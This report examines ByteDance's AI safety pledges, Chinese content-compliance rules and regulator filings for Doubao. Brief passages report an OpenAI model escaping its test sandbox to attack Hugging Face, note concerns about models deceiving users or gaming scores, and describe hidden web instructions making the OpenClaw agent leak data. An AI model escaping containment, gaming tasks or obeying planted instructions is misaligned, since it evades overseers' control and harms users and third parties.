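# ByteDance's AI safety commitments, content compliance and safety research

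## ByteDance's AI products and the meaning of safety in Chinese rules

ByteDance, the Beijing company behind the short-video app TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, is also one of China's largest developers of artificial intelligence. Its chatbot, Doubao ("bean bun"), opened to outside testers in August 2023 and now leads the Chinese market. Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026) reports that the research firm QuestMobile counted 382.3 million monthly Doubao users in June 2026, more than twice as many as Qwen, the rival app from the e-commerce group Alibaba.

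Two things make it hard to say what ByteDance does about the safety of its AI. ByteDance is a group of companies, and a promise or filing usually comes from only one of them. The Chinese word translated as "safety" also covers several problems that specialists elsewhere treat separately.

### Who does what inside the company

Seed, ByteDance's research division, builds the models. ByteDance's *Disclaimer* page for Seed's website lists eight teams, including ones for language models, vision, speech and robotics, and one called Responsible AI. A separate product group runs the Doubao chatbot app. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud company, sells other businesses access to the models to use in their own products. It also uses the Doubao name, so "Doubao 1.6" in Caixin's *ByteDance Pulls Ahead in China’s AI Cloud Race* (2025) means a model for corporate customers, not a version of the chatbot.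 At the time, Volcano Engine had nearly half of China's market for language models delivered over the public cloud.

In July 2026 ByteDance broke up Feishu, its workplace software business (called Lark abroad), and divided the staff between the other two groups. Caixin (2026) reported that Feishu's product developers joined Doubao under Zhao Qi, who already ran the chatbot. Feishu's sales staff joined Volcano Engine's in a new unit under Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai. The new unit also handles customer support for the models, according to TechNode (2026), so businesses would presumably take complaints about a model's behaviour there rather than to Seed. Responsibility for safety is divided in roughly the same way. Seed trains a model, Zhao's organisation offers it to the Chinese public, and Tan's sells it to companies that make many of the later decisions themselves. ByteDance also has a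 new safety department.

Sources use different names for the developer and its model. ByteDance's *Privacy Policy* (2024) for Seed's website defines the "Doubao Team" as Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology Co., Ltd. and its subsidiaries and affiliates. KrASIA (2023), reporting the chatbot's launch, credited it to "Douyin Group (formerly ByteDance)" and named the underlying model as Yunque, or Skylark in English. The Beijing Municipal Government still used the older model name in *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), which says a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant draws on "Douyin's Skylark".

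This matters because Chinese regulators deal with legal entities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, publishes a list of the generative AI services that have completed its filing procedure, and each entry names the filing entity, as DataGuidance's *China* (2024) explains. A search of this list for "ByteDance" can easily miss a ByteDance model.

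Readers may credit all of ByteDance with a safety pledge that only one of its companies made. "A subsidiary of ByteDance" signed the AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary Chinese pledge of December 2024, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda. The subsidiary, a cloud company, can promise to test the models it sells, but its signature does not establish whether that promise also binds the researchers who train those models or the team behind the chatbot. That depends on what the parent company has agreed to.

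### What *anquan* covers

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety", which in English usually suggests protection from accidents, and "security", which suggests protection from enemies. Article 3 of China's main rules for chatbots, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), commits the state to giving equal weight to development and *anquan*, and a translator has to choose between the two English words. The English version of the AI Safety Commitments uses both, with "AI safety and security" where the Chinese has only *anquan*.

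In documents about AI the word can point to at least three different jobs.

Content compliance means keeping a model's output within the law and the state's rules on permitted speech. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English translation) lists violence, obscenity and "false and harmful information" among the content that providers must keep out. Political content matters at least as much. In 2025 the China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named no programmes and returned stock text about the government's work to protect the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen recommended some and added praise for official preservation work. The test did not include ByteDance's Doubao.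 A set of sample test questions sold as a supplement to the national standard places even Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity".

Data and system security is the older sense of "safety" in the technology industry. It means protecting personal information, customers' files and the computers that hold them. The Volcano Engine *数据保护协议* (data processing addendum, 2021), part of the company's standard contract terms, is typical. It sets out duties for processing and securing the customer data and personal information that pass through Volcano Engine's products. These duties do not cover harmful chatbot answers, so a company could meet all of them even if its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice.

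Frontier risk is the risk that highly capable models cause severe harm, for example by helping with weapons or cyberattacks or by escaping human control. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system, and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A filter for political content or a data protection contract would have done little to prevent this.

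Observers disagree about how far the Chinese term *anquan* now covers frontier risk. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, reported that contacts close to the regulators described the working definition of safety as security and control of information. He also reported that the leading laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, agreed that *anquan* has mostly meant public safety and social stability, but thought the meaning was beginning to widen. He pointed to the attention President Xi Jinping gave AI safety in the opening speech.

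A similar dispute surrounds the December 2024 pledge. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers want similar safeguards against catastrophe. The China Media Project replied that ten of the pledge's 17 signers had also contributed to a national standard that puts political security at the top of its list of risks. It argued that the standard is a better guide than the pledge to what the signers mean by "safety".

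Graylin's evidence comes from a week of conversations with people he does not name, and none of it is specifically about ByteDance. But it fits the published rules, which describe forbidden content in detail. When a Chinese company reports that it has carried out a "safety assessment", it most likely means content compliance, and there is little reason to assume more unless the company mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

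### The regulator, the standards committee and the industry alliance

Of the four bodies that matter most here, only the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market. It issued the Interim Measures jointly with six other state bodies, including the ministries responsible for public security, education and industry, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. The CAC is a Communist Party body as well as a government one, and some official announcements use its party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. It also keeps two registers that ByteDance has to deal with, one for algorithms and one for generative AI services able to influence public opinion. Providers must carry out a safety assessment before entering a service in the second register. Applications for that register go to the provincial cyberspace office and then to the national CAC, according to the Guangzhou Municipal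 Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The CAC can also order a provider to correct a breach and suspend the service if the provider refuses.

The Interim Measures apply only to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Doubao is covered, but a model that Seed trains and keeps for its own researchers is not, however capable it is. Going by the article's wording, Dola, ByteDance's assistant for users abroad, is not covered either. This leaves a gap for frontier risk, because a model can be stolen or can misbehave in testing before the public has used it.

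TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes technical standards such as GB/T 45654-2025, which sets safety requirements and tests for generative AI services. It cannot fine anyone, and the "T" in the number marks a standard as recommended, not compulsory. But in practice such standards are close to compulsory, because a public chatbot has to satisfy the CAC before launch and the CAC uses them to judge it. Companies help write the standards, so developers have some say over how their own products will be tested.

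The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that publishes research, runs tests and helps to draft standards. It also runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the association of companies and institutes that issued the AI Safety Commitments. Graylin and colleagues group CAICT with TC260 as "standards bodies", which describes their work fairly but can suggest that they have equal authority. A company that ignores a TC260 standard may fail its filing with the CAC, while one that ignores an AIIA pledge would probably only be embarrassed.

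### How developers make a chatbot, and where the rules enter

A chatbot like Doubao begins with pretraining. Engineers train a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers, on an enormous quantity of text. At each point, the network predicts the next word or part of a word, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly. It has learned a lot of grammar and many facts, along with whatever falsehoods and abuse the text contained, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

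Most of a chatbot's manner, including what it refuses, comes from post-training. Staff collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. Then they usually have it produce many answers to the same request, score the answers (with human raters, another model or an automatic check) and adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more common. Seed does not seem to do all of this work at ByteDance. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) mentions a team called Product Posttrain-Chat on the Doubao side.

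The operator adds filters around the finished model. These separate programs check a user's message before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it, and can block or replace either one. An operator can change a filter in minutes, far faster than retraining the model.

Rules on content can enter at any of these stages. Developers can remove forbidden material from the pretraining text, reward approved answers in post-training, or filter the output without changing the model. Outsiders can sometimes tell which method was used. The China Media Project put its Uyghur question to DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, a third-party service, which bypassed any filter on DeepSeek's own app. The model still gave the stock answer, which suggests that DeepSeek had trained it to do so. Because an app can have its own filter, a test of the Doubao app and a test of a Doubao model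 through Volcano Engine may give different results, and both can be correct.

Alignment is the effort to make a model reliably do what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw during training. It uses much the same post-training methods as content compliance, and a model that has learned to avoid a political subject is, in a narrow technical sense, aligned with its developer's wishes. But alignment researchers mostly worry about other problems, such as a model deceiving its users or finding a way to score well without doing the task.

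Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. A good red team changes its approach when an attack fails, disguises its requests and looks for weaknesses the developer hasn't thought of. As the China Media Project describes it, the version in the Chinese standard is closer to an exam, in which the developer asks the model a set of prepared questions and checks the answers. This can show whether a model handles known topics as the rules require, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

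### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about ByteDance's safety work rest on four sorts of source, and they do not deserve equal trust.

Chinese rules impose legal duties on ByteDance. The Interim Measures, for example, require providers to take effective steps against discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other traits when they select training data and design algorithms. The text of a rule shows that the duty exists, but it is not evidence that ByteDance has complied.

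Signers face no penalty for breaking a voluntary promise such as the AI Safety Commitments. Such a promise's value depends on whether its wording is precise enough for an outsider to notice a breach and whether the signers later report what they did.

Company descriptions include everything ByteDance publishes about its own work, from research papers to the list of teams on Seed's website. They are often the only source on what happens inside the company, and ByteDance chooses what they include. The website shows that a Responsible AI team exists, but not how many people it has or whether it can delay a launch.

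In an outside check, somebody other than ByteDance runs the test or inspects the records. The China Media Project's exercise is a small example, with few questions and three models, though anyone can repeat it. Deeper checks need access that companies seldom have to give. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains its own large models, perhaps the most technically capable tester in China, but found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand access to a company's models before release.

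A completed CAC filing does not fit neatly under any of these. The regulator has reviewed the service, so the filing is stronger evidence than the company's own word. According to DataGuidance, the public list gives a model's name, the filing entity, the territory and a registration number, so an outsider can learn from it that a model passed but not what the tests found.

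## Safety pledges signed, not signed and reported on

ByteDance's best-known promise about AI safety is the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, which it signed only through its cloud company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology Co., Ltd. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, gives the English text and the first 17 signers. Other pledges have followed in China and abroad, and ByteDance's position on them varies.

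| Pledge | Subject | ByteDance's position |
|---|---|---|
| Munich election accord, February 2024 | Deceptive AI content in elections | TikTok signed |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Severe risks from the most capable models | Not listed as a signer |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Safety management at Chinese AI companies | Volcano Engine signed |
| China framework, July 2025 | Revised text of the December 2024 pledge | No published list of company signers |
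| EU code of practice, July 2025 | General-purpose models offered in the EU | Not on the first list of signers |
| AIIA agent safety commitments, February 2026 | AI agents | Unknown: 13 companies signed |
| Personal data pact, July 2026 | Personal data and AI agents | Volcano Engine signed |

### What a signer of the AI Safety Commitments has to do

Commitment I requires a signer to put someone in charge of AI safety, set up teams to assess risks, and manage those risks from a model's development through to its use. The signer must also set "realistic safety risk baselines", in effect the level of risk it will accept, and take suitable precautions when it releases a model openly. An outsider can check whether a company has announced a safety team. The baseline matters more, but the signer chooses it and does not have to publish it.

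Commitment II requires specialists to red-team a model before each release or update. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Businesses in these fields buy AI, so the tests are as much about selling a dependable product as about preventing harm. The commitment sets no pass mark, and signers do not promise to hold back a model that fails. Outsiders cannot judge how thorough the testing was unless the company publishes its results.

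Commitment III requires signers to protect their data. They must look for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. They must also encrypt customers' data, restrict access to it and stop models from revealing it. Outside researchers can test whether a model reveals private information by trying to extract it, but they can't check the encryption or access controls without an audit.

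Commitment IV, on infrastructure, covers monitoring hardware and software, running penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), and having an incident procedure that makes clear who is responsible. Outsiders sometimes find security holes, but they will rarely learn whether the incident procedure works unless an incident becomes public.

Commitment V, on transparency, is the easiest to check because anyone can look for the disclosures it requires. A signer must disclose its safety measures, describe its models' abilities and limits, and use model documentation, service agreements or other means to warn the public of risks. The standard is low, though. A sentence in the terms of service warning that answers may be wrong would arguably meet part of it.

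Under Commitment VI, signers promise to research frontier safety and share the findings. The text mentions bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, and in embodied intelligence, mainly robots. ByteDance researchers have published work that would count, including AgentArmor, a defence for agents. But a signer could claim to have met the commitment by publishing one paper a year.

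American companies' record on similar promises is not encouraging. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about pledges from 2023. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though a zero may reflect a lack of disclosure more than poor security. Commitments III and IV are difficult to assess for the same reason, since companies have good reasons to keep security details private, which leaves outsiders with nothing to judge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their promises in a form that others can verify.

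### The intern case

In October 2024, two months before the pledge, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial products or large language models, and that online accounts of the damage were greatly exaggerated.

Commitment IV does not clearly cover the intern's interference with training. Signers promise to monitor and protect the software and hardware "used in AI system deployments", which most naturally means the systems that run a finished model. Penetration tests usually imitate an intruder rather than someone who, like an intern, already has legitimate access. Commitment III covers only the data used in training, and someone can ruin a training run without touching the data.

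The promise of an incident procedure fits better, if read generously enough to include training. So does the duty in commitment I to manage risk throughout development. Neither would require ByteDance to tell the public. If the same thing happened today, the company could keep its promises and say nothing, and outsiders could not tell whether it had handled the incident well or badly.

The intern also worked on ByteDance's commercial technology team, not at Volcano Engine, so it is unclear whether the pledge would have applied.

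### Whether the signature binds Seed

The pledge has no penalty for breaking it, so "binding" can only mean that people may fairly hold a company to it. On a literal reading, they may hold only Volcano Engine to it. The list does not include ByteDance's parent company or Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology, which the privacy policy for Seed's website places at the head of the "Doubao Team".

China Telecom also signed through an AI subsidiary, and Alibaba through Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd., so signing through a subsidiary is not suspicious in itself. But Volcano Engine mainly sells models that Seed has built, whereas China Telecom's subsidiary builds models.

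The pledge arguably still applies to Seed. Signers promise to manage risk over "the entire AI development and deployment life cycle" and to keep training data accurate and free of poisoning. Seed chooses the data and runs the training for Doubao models, so Volcano Engine can keep these promises for those models only if Seed cooperates.

CAICT, the state research academy that drafted the pledge, has described the weakness of such arrangements. According to its 2026 report on AI safety governance in industry, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, large companies usually place AI safety under one business unit, which then struggles to coordinate engineers, lawyers and IT staff across the group. CAICT writes that a small department can hardly move a big corporation. The passage is not about ByteDance, but ByteDance's cloud company would have to influence a research division that it depends on for its main product.

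ByteDance has not said that the commitments apply to the whole group, so citing them as a promise about a model that Seed has trained but not released would assume too much.

### The disclosure round of 2025

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT asked signers to explain by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluation. It referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published plans for severe risks and encouraged them to share their own methods of evaluating risk. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, took the request as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation.

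The results went online in July. By then five more companies had signed (the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE), bringing the total to 22. CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed their practices and that the site presents 43 typical examples, on topics such as team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming and emergency response.

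CAICT's report does not name the 18 of 22 signers that made disclosures. Volcano Engine was more likely than not among them, but neither CAICT nor Concordia AI attributes a disclosure to it. Even a confirmed disclosure might not be informative. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), on that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes the disclosures as brief and fairly generic, with little detail about what each company does.

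Elsewhere in its report, CAICT gives examples from named companies. Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety, China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risk, and iFlytek audits the code of its training platform. ByteDance's businesses appear as content platforms. Toutiao, its news app, is cited for blocking more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content in 2024, and TikTok for attaching information about where media came from. The report is the most detailed official account of the pledge's first year, and it has almost nothing on how ByteDance tests or governs its models, though this does not show that Volcano Engine failed to report.

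The disclosures were the signers' own descriptions of their work, and no one had yet set up a general check on whether they were true. CAICT treats this as future work, perhaps through controlled tests or cooperation with third parties.

### The seven-point framework of July 2025

CAICT presented a revised text at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state industry research institute. IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) gives the text in Chinese and English. The revision left the first five commitments essentially the same, changed the sixth and added a seventh.

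Under the new commitment VI, signers would assess how people might abuse AI systems "in frontier fields" and prevent that abuse "in high-risk scenarios". This brings the pledge closer to frontier risk. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, spoke at the same session about the danger of AI helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the text does not mention them. As Concordia AI points out, the text does not define frontier risks, and it drops the earlier references to agents and robots.

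The July revision added misuse by people, but it also dropped the December 2024 version's request that signers assess "uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications, without adding an equivalent. That phrase was the only one about the behaviour of the system itself, and the closest the earlier version came to the worry that people might lose control of an AI system. The removal may have been only tidying up, but it makes it harder to describe the new version as simply stronger on frontier risk.

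Under Commitment VII, on international cooperation, signers would join global discussions of AI safety and share what they have learned about identifying and controlling risks. They would also promote public understanding of AI and offer skills training. Both are worthwhile but have little to do with whether a model is safe.

Observers disagree about who signed this version. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it a second round of commitments, with DeepSeek and other important companies conspicuously absent. Concordia AI calls it an update to the existing pledge and, alongside the update, reports an increase from 17 to 22 signers.

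The document's opening lines suggest a simpler explanation. They say the framework was launched by the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, and none is a commercial AI developer. IT Home's account lists no company signers but says CAICT would work with signing companies to put the framework into practice. CAICT's report, six months later, counts 22 signers for the December 2024 pledge but gives no count for the framework.

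It therefore seems unlikely that DeepSeek refused to sign, because there was probably no signing by companies. ByteDance's Volcano Engine signed the six-point text, but nothing public shows that it has accepted the additions on misuse and international cooperation.

### The Seoul commitments and the missing threshold

The closest foreign comparison is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu, as ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reported. The list later grew to 20. MiniMax and 01.AI joined Zhipu as the Chinese signers, and ByteDance is not on it.

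Singer (2025) compared the two pledges in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* and found similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, sometimes in identical language. He thinks the Chinese drafters probably took direct inspiration from the Seoul pledge. The Chinese pledge covers data and infrastructure security more fully and includes a specific line on open-source models.

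The Chinese text has no threshold for severe risk. A company that signed the Seoul commitments must decide in advance what level of risk from a model would be intolerable without further safeguards. It must publish that decision in a safety framework, along with how it will tell when a model is approaching the threshold and what it will do then. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon until safeguards reliably prevent this. Signers also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard is good enough.

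A company can meet the AI Safety Commitments without ever deciding what test result would stop a launch. The text requires testing and a baseline, but the baseline could concern the rate of wrong answers to medical questions. This matters most when a company has an impressive new model, a competitor close behind and a worrying test result, which is the situation the Seoul text was written for. Safety staff could then cite a threshold published a year earlier, and outsiders could criticise the company for ignoring it, but Volcano Engine's pledge sets no such threshold.

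The absence of red lines might be deliberate. Singer suggests that they could have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. Chinese companies might still have accepted them, since Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are on both lists. Singer says the organisers of the Seoul pledge also approached Chinese companies before the summit, but he does not say whether ByteDance was one of them.

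Signing the Seoul commitments would not have guaranteed that ByteDance kept them. After the July 2025 conference, AI Frontiers judged compliance patchy worldwide and wrote that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled the commitments. At that point, the practical difference between ByteDance and Zhipu, a signer, was that critics could accuse only Zhipu of breaking a specific promise.

### Convergence or relabelling

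Besides the similar wording, Singer cites a pattern in Chinese policy as evidence of convergence. China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and he thinks having a domestic version first makes it politically easier to accept an international one. Working groups at AIIA, the industry alliance that issued the pledge, also drafted an earlier pledge in 2019 and 2020, which Singer says laid the groundwork for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. ByteDance built its business on recommendation algorithms, so it has reason to take an AIIA pledge seriously even without a penalty.

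Some later events support him. CAICT followed up with the signers for details, held up OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans as examples, and added misuse to the pledge's text. The pledge has also gained some recognition abroad. China Daily reported that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared by an international group of experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites the 17 companies' commitments.

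The China Media Project prefers the national standard as a guide to what signers mean by safety, partly because of its timing. Its researcher Alex Colville points out that the standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the signers knew what officials meant by safety testing when they promised to do it. The project's best example is Zhipu, which regularly attends international meetings on AI safety and signed the Seoul commitments. Yet when Colville asked Zhipu's model about democratisation in Taiwan, its answer was that no such process existed.

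That is good evidence about Zhipu's model, but it does not quite refute Singer. A company can censor its chatbot on Taiwan and also worry about biological weapons, and many engineers would see no conflict between the two. The sceptics have a strong case, though, that the pledge adds little to what companies were already doing. A developer that runs the question-and-answer tests the regulator expects can describe them as red-teaming and claim to have met much of commitment II. A cloud company already needs data protection and network security for legal and commercial reasons.

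The pledge can also be read sceptically as industrial policy, and the text supports this reading fairly well. The opening paragraph presents safety as a way to "support high-quality development", seize new opportunities and earn the world's trust, and the tests concentrate on sectors that buy AI. This doesn't make the promises insincere, since a hospital is better off with a tested model. But it suggests that the drafters were mostly thinking about whether customers and foreign governments would trust Chinese products.

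For ByteDance, the industrial reading fits best. The company signed through its business that sells models to other companies, and it has not signed the international pledge that would have required it to say when it would stop. The case for convergence would be much stronger if Seed had signed, or if ByteDance had publicly told CAICT which test results would delay a launch.

### TikTok's pledges and the European code

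Outside China, ByteDance has made its AI commitments mainly through TikTok. In February 2024, TikTok and other technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They agreed to help detect this content and to respond when it spread on their services. TikTok has also adopted C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to an image or video. CAICT lists TikTok with Meta and OpenAI as a user of the standard and notes that the record is easily lost when people compress, edit or repost a file.

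These pledges cover what people upload and see on TikTok, whichever company's AI made it. They include no promise about how Seed trains or tests its models, so TikTok's name on an AI pledge is not evidence about Doubao.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a convenient, detailed way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, severe risks. No ByteDance company was on the first list of signers, which the European Commission published in August 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements for any model it places on the EU market and show by other means that it does. ByteDance's absence from the list therefore does not show that it has broken any rule.

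### Newer pledges on agents and personal data

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed AIIA commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether ByteDance signed. This gap matters because an agent can read a user's email or run commands on a computer, so a mistake or an attack can do far more damage than a bad answer from a chatbot.

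Within weeks, Chinese authorities were dealing with a practical example, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had spread rapidly in China. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make it leak data. AIIA focused on the cloud companies that host such agents, collecting examples of good practice and running security tests. A company in Volcano Engine's business would be an obvious subject for this work whether or not it had signed in February.

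In July 2026 the China Internet Association, an industry body, issued a pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported that Volcano Engine was among the first signers, with Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and 27 other companies. The pact is about protecting personal information, so signing it does not commit a company to preventing other agent failures, such as deleting the wrong files or pursuing a task recklessly.

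### What Volcano Engine promises its customers

Volcano Engine is most specific about safety when addressing potential customers. Its 2025 white paper on generative AI security, *生成式AI安全白皮书*, describes several protections in addition to content filtering.

Zero retention of sessions means that the service does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers once the work is done. Customers can also hold their own encryption keys and so control who can unlock their stored data. With confidential inference, the model runs inside a protected part of the hardware, so even the cloud company's staff should not be able to read the material as the model processes it. These are meaningful protections for a bank or a law firm. A specialist auditor could test them, but an ordinary customer would have to take them on trust.

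Volcano Engine is also certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside auditor must examine the company before it is certified, so the certificate is better evidence than a signed pledge. But the auditor checks whether the company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, not whether a particular model is safe. CAICT observes that developers find it hard to turn the abstract requirements of such standards into practical steps.

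The white paper carries a disclaimer of warranty, so a customer who discovered that Volcano Engine had kept its sessions would have difficulty relying on the paper in a dispute. The February 2025 version of Volcano Engine's data processing addendum governs how the company handles customer data unless the two sides have a separate agreement, and it overrides conflicting data terms in other customer contracts. A business that needs zero retention would be safer with that promise written into the addendum or a separate agreement.

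## Registration of algorithms and models with the regulator

Unlike the pledges, registration with the CAC is a legal requirement for ByteDance to offer Doubao to the Chinese public. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires the provider of any generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a safety assessment. The provider must also file the algorithm under the rules for recommendation algorithms that the CAC and three other state bodies issued in December 2021.

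A chatbot like Doubao has to go through both algorithm filing and generative AI service filing. The CAC cites the Interim Measures as its authority for the service filing, although Article 17 of the Measures does not mention a separate filing for the service or its model.

The Interim Measures do not define which services can influence opinion. The law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), a guide to algorithm filing and security assessment, advises companies to read the phrase broadly, since any service open to the general public may qualify. Calling a product a test version may not secure the Article 2 exemption for models not offered to the mainland public, since Han Kun warns that a trial with enough users may already count as a public service.

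### Algorithm filing

A company files an algorithm through a CAC website. It first enters its own details and, once the CAC has accepted them, adds the algorithm and the product that uses it. The Guangzhou guide lists four documents: a signed undertaking, a description of how the company assigns responsibility for algorithm safety, the company's assessment report on its own algorithm, and a text for publication.

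The operator of a service offered to the public must file with the regulator. Any company that supplies the technology for AI-generated or altered media must also file. If one ByteDance company runs the Doubao app and another provides the model, both may have to file.

The 2021 rules give a provider ten working days after launch to file, so the procedure is closer to notifying the regulator than to asking permission. The CAC then has 30 working days to process the filing. Han Kun found that this usually took two to three months because applicants often had to correct their papers. The evidence about safety comes from the company's own report. The CAC publishes accepted filings in batches. A provider must update its entry when the details change and cancel it when the service ends.

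### Generative AI service filing

The service filing is the main obstacle. According to Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023), the new rules required clearance before a service opened to users in China. The provider carries out a safety assessment, now using the tests in GB/T 45654-2025, and applies through its provincial cyberspace office. Han Kun found the assessments demanding in 2023, before the standard existed. They covered staffing, internal rules, data security and content review. The police and the industry ministry run separate security assessments, which companies can easily confuse with the CAC's.

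The provider does the first round of testing. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, officials can then require it to explain where its training data came from, how much it used, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works. It must also give them technical help. The Interim Measures do not specify how much of that testing the officials should repeat. The Beijing Municipal Government reported that several national authorities had reviewed the Mercedes-Benz voice assistant, but did not say what they checked.

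The public sees only an entry in a list, and that list has grown quickly. The total was 439 generative AI services at the end of June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). It had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notices.

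GB/T 45654-2025 requires a provider to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update, but it does not define "important". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026. A change need not involve a new model. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple had extended its filed AI service to tablets and laptops. Developers update their models far more often than the CAC records changes, so most updates probably lead to an internal reassessment at most. The CAC's list of filings does not show which version of Doubao the regulator reviewed.

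### ByteDance's own filings

In June 2023, before Doubao opened, the CAC published its first list of registered algorithms for generating or altering media. TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023) reported that ByteDance affiliates were on it. TechNode described the list as 41 companies, but Han Kun counted 41 algorithms, so one company may have had several entries.

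The service filing followed at the end of August. On 30 August Bloomberg reported that the CAC had cleared a handful of companies. Several confirmed their approval, while ByteDance opened its chatbot to the public and did not respond to questions. The next day, *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) listed ByteDance among the companies that had opened their models after official approval. Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* reported that this first batch contained 11 models and also named ByteDance. The Interim Measures had been in force for about two weeks, so the reviewers had either started before the measures took effect or completed the first reviews quickly.

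The approved model was Skylark (Yunque), on which Doubao then ran. The press named ByteDance as the successful applicant, but the company in the CAC's list is probably Beijing Douyin Information Service Co., Ltd. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reports that this company wholly owns Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology, which heads the "Doubao Team". Chuntian Zhiyun was founded only in July 2023, so it would have had little time to prepare its own filing. Searching the CAC's list for 云雀 (Yunque) and 抖音 (Douyin) as well as 豆包 (Doubao) is more likely to find ByteDance's entry.

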